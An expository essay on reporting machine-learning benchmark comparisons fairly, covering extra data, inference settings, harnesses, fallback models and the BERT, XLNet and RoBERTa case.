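# Reporting machine-learning benchmark comparisons fairly when systems use extra data or inference-time enhancements

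## What a benchmark score depends on

Researchers compare machine-learning systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are shared tests with fixed questions and a fixed way of marking the answers. Two scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. One system may have learned from more data, been trained better, or had several attempts at each question, and the gap between the scores then reflects these additions as well as any new idea. The usual remedy is to report each system with and without the additions, and to compare systems under the same conditions. This takes some care, because a score depends on more factors than most tables of results show.

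### Benchmarks, baselines and leaderboards

A machine-learning system learns from examples. To train an image classifier, for instance, a program adjusts the classifier's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers mostly match the labels on a large set of pictures. Because the classifier could do well on those pictures by memorising them, researchers train it on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its performance on another, the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, bases the definition of a benchmark on this split. Under that definition, model builders compete, may do anything they like with the training set, and are ranked by their results on the test set.

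*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In its MNIST example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so the field regards MNIST as solved. The standard version of ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The organisers never released the test labels, so papers report accuracy on the validation images instead. Researchers can therefore tune their systems on the same images used for the published score,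 which makes the evaluation less trustworthy.

A leaderboard ranks systems by score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the kind common in competitions, which ranks each team by its best model so far on data that the team cannot see. The state of the art is the highest score reported on a benchmark. A baseline is the system with which researchers compare a new one, and it may be the previous record holder or a familiar older system. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art. This gives them a much stronger reason to obtain a high score than to find out what produced it.

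The arithmetic of a score shows why its origin is a separate matter. Take a finished model m and a test set of n examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. In slightly adapted notation, Freiesleben and Zezulka define the model's error as

error(m) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(m(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the metric, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the test examples are independent of the models, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough, this average is a sound estimate of how m would do on further examples of the same kind. But only m itself, the finished product, enters the formula. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that the same conditions also support a further inference, namely that certain architectures or learning algorithms lead to lower errors than their competitors on the problem. That seems too generous. The inference also requires the competitors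 to be alike in every other respect, and often they are not.

### The ingredients of a score

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, wrote down a formula for those other respects. They were retraining ResNet-50, an image-classifying network from 2015 that many researchers still used as a baseline, and whose reported ImageNet accuracy ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% depending on the paper. Their formula is

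accuracy = f(A, T, N)

where A is the architecture, T the training setting, and N the measurement noise. Under noise they include the overfitting that comes from trying many variants and keeping the best.

Three letters sufficed for their purpose because they held most other things fixed. They used no extra data, and they tested at one main image resolution. Comparisons across the whole field need more letters. The following extension belongs to the present text and not to Wightman and colleagues:

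score = f(A, D, T, I, H, N)

- A is the architecture, the layout of the network's layers and connections.
- D is the training data, including any used for pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before any training for the task.
- T is the training recipe, everything about how a fixed architecture learns from fixed data. It covers the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), the length and schedule of training, augmentation (altered copies of the training examples) and regularization (measures against memorising).
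- I is the inference procedure, the way the finished model produces its answers, such as how many attempts it makes.
- H is the harness, the software around a model in a test: prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Some sources call it a scaffold.
- N is chance, including the luck of picking the best of several runs.

A paper's method is the idea it proposes, often a new architecture, excluding the data and techniques used with it. The condition of a score is the combination of D, T, I and H used to obtain it. The inputs to f interact, since a recipe that suits one architecture may suit another badly. Wightman and colleagues therefore warn that even a shared training procedure can favour one architecture over another.

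The boundaries between the letters are not sharp, so a choice can end up under the wrong one. Wightman and colleagues' table of training recipes includes the test crop ratio, which is an inference choice that sets how much of each test image the network sees. Changing it from the customary 0.875 to their 0.95 moved the average accuracy from 80.18% to 80.24%, well within the variation between runs. Test resolution had a larger effect. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, rose from 82.4% to 82.7% when they used test images of 256 by 256 pixels instead of 224 by 224, with no further training.

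Inference and harness matter much more for language models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government evaluation bodies, lists the inference settings that evaluators should record. These include temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, and reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning effort generally improves results but costs more. The choice of provider can also matter, since different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

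The harness can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems graded by running the model's code against tests, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a more extreme recent case, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model's best score on a set of puzzle games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a similar jump to two API settings, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that compacts long conversations. These settings could be classed as inference or harness, and the choice matters little as long as they are reported.

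The conditions of a benchmark test often change while its name stays the same. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic obtained its SWE-bench Verified scores. For Claude 4, the company turned reasoning off, and it seems to have done the same for Opus 4.5, averaging over 5 trials. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials. Any rise in score from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could therefore reflect both the new model and the new inference setting. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 problems, so its figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

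A benchmark score depends partly on chance. A number called the seed determines the random steps in training a network, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the images. Wightman and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with the same recipe under 100 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a minimum of 79.50% and a maximum of 79.98%. Reporting only the best run would therefore add about a quarter of a point to the average without any improvement to the system. The gain would not reliably carry over to other images, since a different seed scored highest on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 newer images.

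Small test sets make score differences harder to interpret. Epoch AI ran an open model, gpt-oss, on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point gap is about twelve questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much.

### One-sided comparisons

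Most problems in comparing benchmark scores fairly come from extra data and inference-time enhancements. Extra data is any training data, labeled or unlabeled, beyond what the benchmark supplies or its rules assume. An inference-time enhancement is anything done after training to raise the score. For example, a language model may generate several answers to each question and submit the most common one.

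Now suppose an older system and a new one, each scored with and without the same additions. The figures are invented.

| | Plain | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| New system | 77.0% | 81.5% |

The makers of the new system publish 81.5%, their headline score. They set it against the 76.0% that they found in the older paper, and they credit their method with a gain of 5.5 points. This is a one-sided comparison. A like-for-like comparison stays within one column, where the systems share the same condition, and it gives the method 1 point in plain form or 1.5 points with the additions. Those two answers need not agree, since an addition may help one system more than the other, but neither is anywhere near 5.5. The published gain breaks down as follows:

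81.5 − 76.0 = (77.0 − 76.0) + (81.5 − 77.0)

The first bracket, 1 point, is the method's gain in plain form. The second, 4.5 points, is the new system's gain from the additions. This second gain is positive whenever the additions work, and researchers have little reason to keep an addition that lowers their score, so the error in a one-sided comparison nearly always favours the enhanced system. Readers also can't work out the two missing scores from the two published ones. If the new system had scored 75.0% in plain form, the method would have lowered the plain-form score, but the published comparison would have been the same.

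This can happen without bad faith, because retraining someone else's system is expensive and copying a number from an earlier paper is free. Wightman and colleagues state that most papers on architectures compare against results from older publications, which may have used weaker training recipes. The imbalance grows over time. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who take up a benchmark late can draw on many specialised strategies and know-how for scoring well on it. They copy the settings of earlier successes and sometimes start from networks that others have already trained, while the old baseline keeps its original score.

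Evidence from image recognition suggests that published rankings have some value. The essay announcing Hardt's book, also titled *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. Researchers trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking, although accuracies do not carry over between datasets. The order of those architectures therefore seems to have been real, even if the size of the gaps is open to question. Rankings of language models are less certain, according to the essay, because evaluators generally do not know what data a model has seen, and a worse model may simply have been better prepared for the test.

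### Why "trick" is a loose word

Most of these additions are legitimate, though practitioners often call them tricks, which makes them sound like cheating. A better training recipe is a real improvement that anyone can adopt, and *ResNet strikes back* is almost entirely about such recipes. Averaging several predictions is just as legitimate if the user has enough computing power. Dehghani and colleagues make the narrower complaint that some recipes for a high score work only on a single task or setup, which is a reason to test them elsewhere rather than ban them.

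Some practices are wrong even when everybody follows them. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Another is adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score. NAAIMES ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing, and advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on a separate set.

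Ordinary additions are a problem only when one side alone uses them or when their use isn't disclosed. NAAIMES calls for always marking every model's answers the same way, but it allows more variation in how the models produce them. Evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant if they want to know whether a given prompt works better for one model than for another. To learn what a model can do, they should look for the conditions that suit it, since a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its capabilities. Both aims are reasonable, and they can produce very different scores for the same model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accommodates both by including results from a standard harness and from one that uses the provider's own features, and by plotting the same model at several levels of reasoning effort.

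## Which claim a comparison supports: method, model or whole system

Suppose a company releases a language model that beats its main rival on a programming benchmark. A researcher may take the result as evidence that the company's new way of training works. A developer may expect the model to do better than the rival inside the developer's own software, and a buyer may expect the finished product to fix more bugs. One score can't settle all of this, because each conclusion rests on a different comparison:

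- A method claim is that a particular idea causes an improvement, all else being equal. The two systems may differ only in the part that the idea changes, whether that is architecture, data, recipe, inference or harness.
- A model claim is that one trained model is better than another under the same test condition. The models may differ in architecture, data and recipe, but inference and harness have to match.
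- A system claim is that a complete system, with every addition allowed, is the best one can get. Everything may differ, provided the makers state what they used and what it cost.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A good method may be used in a badly trained model, and a mediocre model may top a leaderboard because of the excellent software built around it. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between model evaluation and downstream evaluation. Model evaluation addresses the scientific question of which changes to architecture or training data improve accuracy, so it mostly concerns the method claims in the list above. Downstream evaluation addresses the engineering question of which product to use, so the comparison should include the price in dollars.

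A direct comparison of two finished models supports at most a claim about those models. Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that running two checkpoints (saved versions of a trained model) on the same software establishes a difference only between those checkpoints. To attribute the difference to one part of the architecture, researchers need a matched ablation, an experiment that changes only that part.

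Even a claim about the model alone needs more than identical settings, because a shared setting may prevent every model from answering. Verma ran an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. It scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens (word fragments) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Under the shorter limit, a strong model and a weak one would both score close to zero, so the comparison would not show which was better.

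### The quantity a score should estimate

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate. The term is common in drug trials, where *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from ICH, an international council of drug regulators and companies, separates the estimand from the method used to calculate it and from the resulting number. Researchers should choose the estimand first, because the same trial can produce several defensible numbers.

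*The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) gives an example from PIONEER 1, a diabetes trial that compared semaglutide with a placebo. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could take rescue medication, and more patients on the placebo needed it. Rescue medication also lowers blood sugar, so a plain comparison of the two groups tends to make semaglutide look weaker than it would if nobody had access to other drugs. A doctor deciding how to start treatment may well want the plain comparison, but a pharmacologist studying the drug itself probably wants to know its effect without rescue medication.

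Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies the same idea to agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to carry out tasks. An agent's score reflects its whole configuration: the base model, harness, tools, prompts, stopping rule, budget and method of judging success. Huang argues that a claim about the model alone requires extra evidence, such as tests of each model in several harnesses and of several models in each harness.

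The choice of judge can change which system ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded attempts at web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts judged the attempts, but GPT-4o ranked first when a small language model did. The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. On tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, Huang compared pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, with pass@4, which counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. For the four systems that Huang could compare directly, pass@4 was 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than pass@1. Pass@4 is a reasonable measure for someone who can recognise the successful attempt and discard the others. Pass@1 is the relevant measure when a failed attempt has real consequences, such as an airline's agent cancelling the wrong ticket.

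### Testing whether one agent beats another

Huang's procedure takes two leaderboard entries, a and b, and tests whether the published records justify ranking a above b. Somewhat simplified, it runs as follows:

1. State the target: which kinds of task count and with what weights, who or what judges success, and the smallest difference that matters, called the margin m. Huang uses 2 percentage points unless there is a reason to choose another value.
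2. Check that both systems have results for every kind of task in the target. If one has none for some kind, the comparison is "unsupported".
3. Calculate each system's score as Σ wₓ · pₓ, where wₓ is the weight of task type x and pₓ is the system's success rate on it.
4. Subtract b's score from a's to get the gap Δ, and estimate a 95% interval from L to U by repeatedly resampling the tasks. System a wins only if L > 0 and Δ ≥ m, and b wins only if U < 0 and Δ ≤ −m. Otherwise the comparison is "underpowered".
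5. If both expert and automatic judgments are available, check that they select the same winner. If they disagree, the comparison is "verifier-sensitive".
6. Check whether the new weights reverse the published order, or move the gap by clearly more than m. If so, the comparison is "target-sensitive". A comparison that passes every check is "stable".

In the running example, two submissions to SWE-bench Verified have success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, or 396 and 394 of its 500 problems. The published ranking correctly shows which submission solved more of these problems, but a difference of two is weak evidence that the same submission would do better on other problems.

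Huang then applied the procedure to all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, giving each of the benchmark's 12 code repositories equal weight. Five pairs were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. When Huang widened the intervals to account for making 45 comparisons, none of the gaps could be distinguished from zero.

The top ten may still differ in quality despite these numbers. A real gap of one point would be labeled "underpowered" however many problems the benchmark had, because it falls inside the margin. The equal weighting also adds uncertainty, since a repository with few problems counts as much as one with many. One of the leading submissions has a reweighted score of 76.8% with an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%, about 14 points wide, whereas a standard interval for a raw score of 79% on 500 problems is about 7 points wide. Paired tests on the published mix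 of problems might therefore distinguish a few more of the pairs. Still, a reader who picks the top entry over the fourth based only on rank is relying mostly on luck.

On tau2-bench, all six pairwise comparisons among the four comparable systems were underpowered, so the choice between one attempt and four affected the scores much more clearly than the choice of system did. Few benchmark makers run such checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

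A stable result still supports only a claim about the two configurations compared. Huang states that the label does not identify the causal effect of a model or harness. Identifying that effect requires changing one thing at a time.

### The argument for reporting both scores

The case for reporting a system with and without its additions rests on five premises:

1. A score depends on the condition as well as on the method.
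2. Most additions would also raise the score of the baseline.
3. A method deserves credit only for the improvement that would remain if both systems had the same additions.
4. Readers can't work out that improvement from an enhanced score for the new system and a plain score for the old one.
5. The people who built the new system can measure the missing scores more easily than their readers can.

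If these are true, researchers who make a method claim should report both their system and the baseline with and without the additions.

The measurements in the previous section support premise 1, and premise 4 is arithmetic. Premise 2 is empirical, and Kapoor and colleagues found an example of it in three published agents for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three agents run the model's code on example tests. If the code fails, LDB debugs it, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write about its mistake before trying again. The agents' developers credited these elaborate steps with the gains.

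But these agents can all retry after a failed test, while the plain models used as baselines could not. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a "warming" baseline that lets the plain model retry too, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. They found no significant difference in accuracy between this baseline and the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The agents' designs may still help on harder problems, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, but the HumanEval scores were not evidence for them.

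Premise 3 defines "all else being equal" but doesn't specify whether to compare systems with or without the additions. In the previous section's invented example, the method gained 1 point without the additions and 1.5 points with them. The half-point difference is the interaction between the method and the additions. Researchers should report both gains, since neither is more correct than the other.

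Premise 5 is the weakest. Researchers can usually switch off their own additions, but the baseline may be a commercial model that they can neither retrain nor inspect. They can then at least run ablations on their own system. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argues that authors too often propose many changes at once without ablations, when sometimes only one of the changes produces the gain.

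### Objections from users, designers and budgets

One objection is that only final performance matters. Customers use a coding assistant with its prompts, tools and retries, not the plain model, so a bug fixed by those additions is a real improvement. Researchers who work to raise the plain model's score may neglect the parts of the product that help customers most.

For system claims, the objection is right that a buyer should compare complete products at their actual price. But a developer who already uses retries needs to know how much a new method improves on a baseline with retries. A headline score can also be a poor guide to what users will get. Kapoor and colleagues examined STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over 10 points ahead of the next agent, but it relied on instructions written for those particular tasks,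 such as the exact ending to add to a web address to reach a user's profile. That instruction would fail if a site changed its addresses. So the objection holds only for the buyer's question, when the benchmark resembles the buyer's own situation and the seller states the cost.

People who design methods also object that some methods are built around an addition, so removing it tests them outside their intended range. The Vision Transformer is the classic example. This image classifier makes fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network, an older type that includes ResNet, and it was designed to make up for this with large amounts of data. A low score after training on a small dataset would be a poor measure of its value.

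The answer is to give the baseline the same addition. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, pretrained seven ResNets and six Vision Transformers on JFT-300M, a Google collection of roughly 300 million images. It found that the Vision Transformers needed two to four times less computation to reach the same performance. This comparison is like-for-like, although it covers only the ResNets of the time.

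Later work tested convolutional networks under fairer conditions. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented an updated design, ConvNeXt. Pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, ConvNeXt performed on par with or better than similar-sized Swin Transformers, a popular variant of the Vision Transformer, with the same pretraining. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) reported a similar result with much more computation. A baseline may therefore need some redesign to make full use of an addition, which is a real difficulty for this reply.

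If a method depends on extra data or an inference-time enhancement, a bad score without that addition doesn't refute the method. Its designers should then state the dependence in their claim, for example "better after pretraining on hundreds of millions of images". The score without the addition is still worth publishing, because some readers don't have that many images. If the addition cannot work with any other method, it is part of the method.

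Cost is the hardest objection to answer. With k optional additions, two systems have 2 × 2ᵏ conditions, which is 64 for five additions. Some of these require retraining a model from scratch. Testing alone is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that one run of an agent on the full SWE-bench, with over 2,000 tasks and a limit of $4 per task, could cost over $8,000. Requiring every condition would mostly burden universities and small companies, which are also the least able to win by spending more.

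But the argument above requires only four scores: those of the old and new systems with all additions on and with all of them off. Researchers will already have the headline score. Testing without inference-time enhancements requires no retraining, and sometimes no second test, since an evaluator who keeps the results of four attempts can calculate both pass@1 and pass@4 from them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies how well one can estimate a model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores and those of similar models. Such an estimate could help a buyer who needs a rough figure, but it is poor evidence for a method claim because it assumes that the new model follows the pattern of the old ones, and a new method is interesting mainly when its results depart from that pattern.

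The objection to retraining holds for the largest models, because no company will train one twice just for a comparison. The company can test the method on small models instead, though the gain may not carry over to large ones. Otherwise, it should make claims only about the model or the whole system, which require no extra training runs.

### When the addition is part of the method or model

Whether something counts as an addition depends on the claim. If a paper proposes a new pretraining objective, meaning a new task for the network to learn from during pretraining, removing the pretraining would remove the method. The data is still an addition, so the baseline should be the same architecture pretrained with the older objective, on the same data and for the same amount of computation. Comparing the new method with a network that had no pretraining would only confirm that pretraining helps.

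If a paper proposes a new dataset, the dataset is the method, and the comparison should keep the architecture, objective and amount of training fixed. A paper that introduces both a new objective and a new dataset needs at least one more run, such as the old objective on the new data, to attribute an improvement to either one.

Reasoning is a harder case because it depends partly on the model and partly on how people run it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in early 2025, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for correct answers. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), it scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and 86.7% when its developers took a majority vote over several sampled answers. The lower score supports a claim about the model, since an evaluator can't remove the training from its weights. The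 other 8.8 points come from voting, which any rival could also use. A claim that the training method works needs a comparison with the same model before that training, under the same voting rule.

Equal settings can also mislead. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% in one of Verma's experiments because it used up the limit before it reached an answer. The same limit gave 51.55% in the earlier runs on school mathematics. Verma warns against treating such runs as equivalent. To support a claim about the model, an evaluator should let both models finish and report how many tokens each one used.

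### When a second model answers some of the questions

In June 2026, evaluators had to decide how to score Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with filters that screened each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report in the newsletter The Batch, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, which most evaluators used, Fable 5 refused flagged prompts, and evaluators could either retry them on Opus 4.8 or count them as failures.

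Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, evaluated Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with 64.9 points, about 5 more than the best model from any other developer. The system used Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, so the ranking compared a pair of models with single models.

Drug trials have the same problem with rescue medication, and the ICH guideline describes several ways to handle it. Researchers can use each patient's result whether or not the patient took the extra drug, which corresponds to counting the fallback answers. They can treat the need for rescue medication as a failure. They can also estimate what would have happened without it, but then they must specify exactly which hypothetical scenario they mean. ICH warns that "without additional medication" could mean that none was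 available or that the patient didn't need any. For Fable 5, "without fallback" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that no second model is available, in which case every flagged question counts as a failure. It could also mean that the filters never flag anything, in which case the score measures what the underlying model can do, which outside evaluators could not measure.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), on the successor released that September, shows how far the choice can move a score. On a benchmark called SRE Bench, a fallback model assisted in 195 of 262 tasks. Vals AI reports 22.90% with these tasks scored normally and 10.69% with all of them counted as failures, which works out at 60 and 28 successes. The same figures also yield a third score, for the tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone:

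| Treatment of the 195 assisted tasks | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Score them normally | 60 of 262, or 22.9% | What a customer gets with the fallback switched on |
| Count them as failures | 28 of 262, or 10.7% | What a customer gets if only unaided successes count |
| Leave them out | 28 of 67, or 41.8% | How well the model does on tasks that its filters let through |

The last figure is the most flattering and the easiest to misuse. The 67 remaining tasks are not a random sample and may be easier than the rest. ICH gives a similar warning about comparing groups of patients selected by what happened to them during the trial. Benchmarks have an advantage over trials here because an evaluator can give every system the same 67 tasks and compare the systems fairly on that subset, but the result would not show how they perform on the other 195.

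Counting refusals as failures can affect a broad average much less than a score on a single benchmark. According to The Batch, Vals AI's overall score for Fable 5 in June fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals were counted this way. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

The blended score fairly supports a system claim if the leaderboard names both models. Passing work between models is an ordinary harness technique that other companies are free to use. In 2024, one of Kapoor and colleagues' simple baselines started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones whenever the code failed a test. But the blended score doesn't support a model claim about Fable 5 or a method claim about how Anthropic trained it.

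A provider can also change such a system without changing its name. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a score of 65.5% on the company's software-engineering benchmark at the June release. Anthropic later withdrew the model and rereleased it with added safeguards, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports a new score of 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in fault-diagnosis tasks that use a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model remained in first place, but a customer who had chosen it in June for that kind of work would have needed the new test to learn of the drop.

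## Extra training data

When a second model answers some of the questions on a benchmark, an evaluator can at least count them. Extra data is harder to detect. Two finished models with the same architecture have the same size and speed even if one of them learned from ten times as much text, so readers depend on what the developers disclose. The following list runs from the forms of extra data that are easiest to notice to those that are easiest to overlook:

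- Extra labelled examples are further inputs with correct answers, for the same task or a similar one. Developers have to seek them out, so they usually mention them.
- Extra unlabelled data consists of raw text or images like those in the benchmark. Researchers often have an existing model guess the labels.
- A larger pretraining corpus is easy to miss, because a paper may describe it in a sentence about the set-up and leave it out of the results table.
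- Indirect data reaches a system through another model. A teacher model may write training text or grade the system's answers, or the system may contain a component that somebody else has already trained. The system's own training set can then be small even though a huge amount of data lies behind its score.

### BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa

The best-documented case involves three language models from 2018 and 2019. Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia by picking 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them, and adjusting the network to recover them. Developers then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of one task.

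Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, proposed a different pretraining objective, in which the model fills the gaps one at a time in a random order, and each prediction can use the words already filled in. In their example, "New" and "York" are missing from "New York is a city". Training maximises these quantities:

BERT: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

XLNet: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

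XLNet therefore also learns how the two missing words depend on each other. Parts of its architecture come from Transformer-XL, an earlier network that keeps a memory of the preceding passage. XLNet clearly outscored BERT, but its final version was also trained on about ten times as much text.

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) examined how much of such gains came from new ideas. They improved the training recipe for BERT's larger architecture and pretrained the model first on books and Wikipedia and then on a much larger corpus. The table gives their results on MNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The number of sequences (passages of up to 512 tokens) is the batch size multiplied by the number of training steps.

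| System | Pretraining text | Sequences seen | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6 |
| XLNet, similar data | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 88.4 |
| XLNet, more data | 126 GB | 1.0 billion | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa, similar data | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, more data | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 2.5 billion | 90.0 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 4.1 billion | 90.2 |

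XLNet's best score in this table is 3.2 points above BERT's. Of this gap, 1.8 points remain when both models are trained on the same books and Wikipedia text. The other 1.4 points came with the larger corpus, but that version of XLNet also used a batch size eight times larger and trained on four times as many sequences, so that gain is not purely an effect of data.

RoBERTa's total gain over BERT is 3.6 points:

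90.2 − 86.6 = 2.4 (recipe) + 0.3 (more data) + 0.9 (longer training)

Liu and colleagues achieved two thirds of RoBERTa's gain over BERT on MNLI by improving the training procedure, before they added any text. At that stage, RoBERTa used BERT's data and no new architecture, yet it scored higher on MNLI than XLNet did when trained on similar data.

The 0.3-point gain from ten times as much text may understate the value of data. Liu and colleagues kept the number of steps at 100,000 when they enlarged the corpus, so, going by XLNet's token counts, the model made roughly a hundred passes through the small corpus but only about a dozen through the large one. They then measured the 0.9-point gain from longer training only on the large corpus. Five hundred passes through the small corpus might have helped much less, in which case part of the 0.9 points comes from the interaction between data and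 training length. A run on the small 16 GB corpus for 500,000 steps would have settled this. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their larger corpus was more diverse, so the 0.3 points reflect both changes.

The 2.4 points for the recipe need similar caution. RoBERTa used a batch size of about 8,000 sequences instead of BERT's 256, and even its shortest run processed about three times as many sequences as BERT's training did. It always trained on full-length passages, while BERT used shorter ones for most of its training. It also had a larger vocabulary. Liu and colleagues describe RoBERTa as having BERT's architecture and objective, but it kept only BERT's gap-filling objective and dropped the second, which was to guess whether two passages came from the same document.

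The comparison between RoBERTa and XLNet on similar data therefore favours RoBERTa, which had seen three times as many sequences. Even so, XLNet was slightly ahead on SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding answers in a passage, with an F1 score of 87.8 against 87.3. (F1 gives partial credit for overlapping answers.) A fairer test in the same paper uses smaller models, all trained with the same corpora, batch size and number of steps. XLNet scored 85.6 or 85.8 on MNLI, depending on a setting, and BERT without its second objective scored 84.7. XLNet's method thus seems to have added about a point, a third of what the headline comparison suggested.

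### Keeping ensembles and outside data apart

Liu and colleagues also split their results table for GLUE, a benchmark of nine tasks including MNLI, into two halves. The upper half covers single models, each fine-tuned on one task and scored on the development set, whose answers are public. The lower half covers entries on the official leaderboard, which were ensembles that combined the predictions of several models. RoBERTa's entry used five to seven models per task and averaged 88.5, against 88.4 for XLNet. Readers can compare systems within each half but not across the halves, because both the test questions and the number of models differ.

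For SQuAD 2.0, a dagger marks entries trained on additional question-answering datasets. RoBERTa scored 89.8 on the test set without such data. Two entries with the dagger, an XLNet-based system and XLNet itself, scored 89.9 and 89.1. The dagger lets readers see that RoBERTa ranked second among single models but first among those trained without the additional data.

A system described as single-task can still use labelled data from other tasks. Liu and colleagues describe their GLUE entry as relying only on single-task fine-tuning. For three of the smaller tasks, however, they started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, which has over 390,000 labelled examples, so the model's weights already reflected that data. The paper discloses this, but a reader who looked only for a list of training sets would miss it.

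### XLNet's matched comparisons

The XLNet team ran fairer comparisons, partly because of peer review. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *XLNet* (2019), one reviewer called the comparison with BERT a little unfair. Google had recently released a better BERT, trained by hiding whole words instead of fragments, and the reviewer asked for a comparison with that version on the same corpus. In response, the team used the best of three BERT variants, including this one, as its baseline. XLNet still won on all 11 measures the team lists, but its lead on MNLI was 1.1 points.

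After RoBERTa appeared, Yang and colleagues also retrained XLNet on its full corpus with RoBERTa's hyperparameters (training settings such as batch size). It scored 90.8 on MNLI. Its advantage there over BERT's gap-filling method depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | XLNet | BERT or RoBERTa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet with more data, original BERT | 89.8 | 86.6 | 3.2 |
| Same data, original BERT | 88.4 | 86.6 | 1.8 |
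| Same data, best of three BERTs | 88.4 | 87.3 | 1.1 |
| Large corpora, RoBERTa's hyperparameters | 90.8 | 90.2 | 0.6 |

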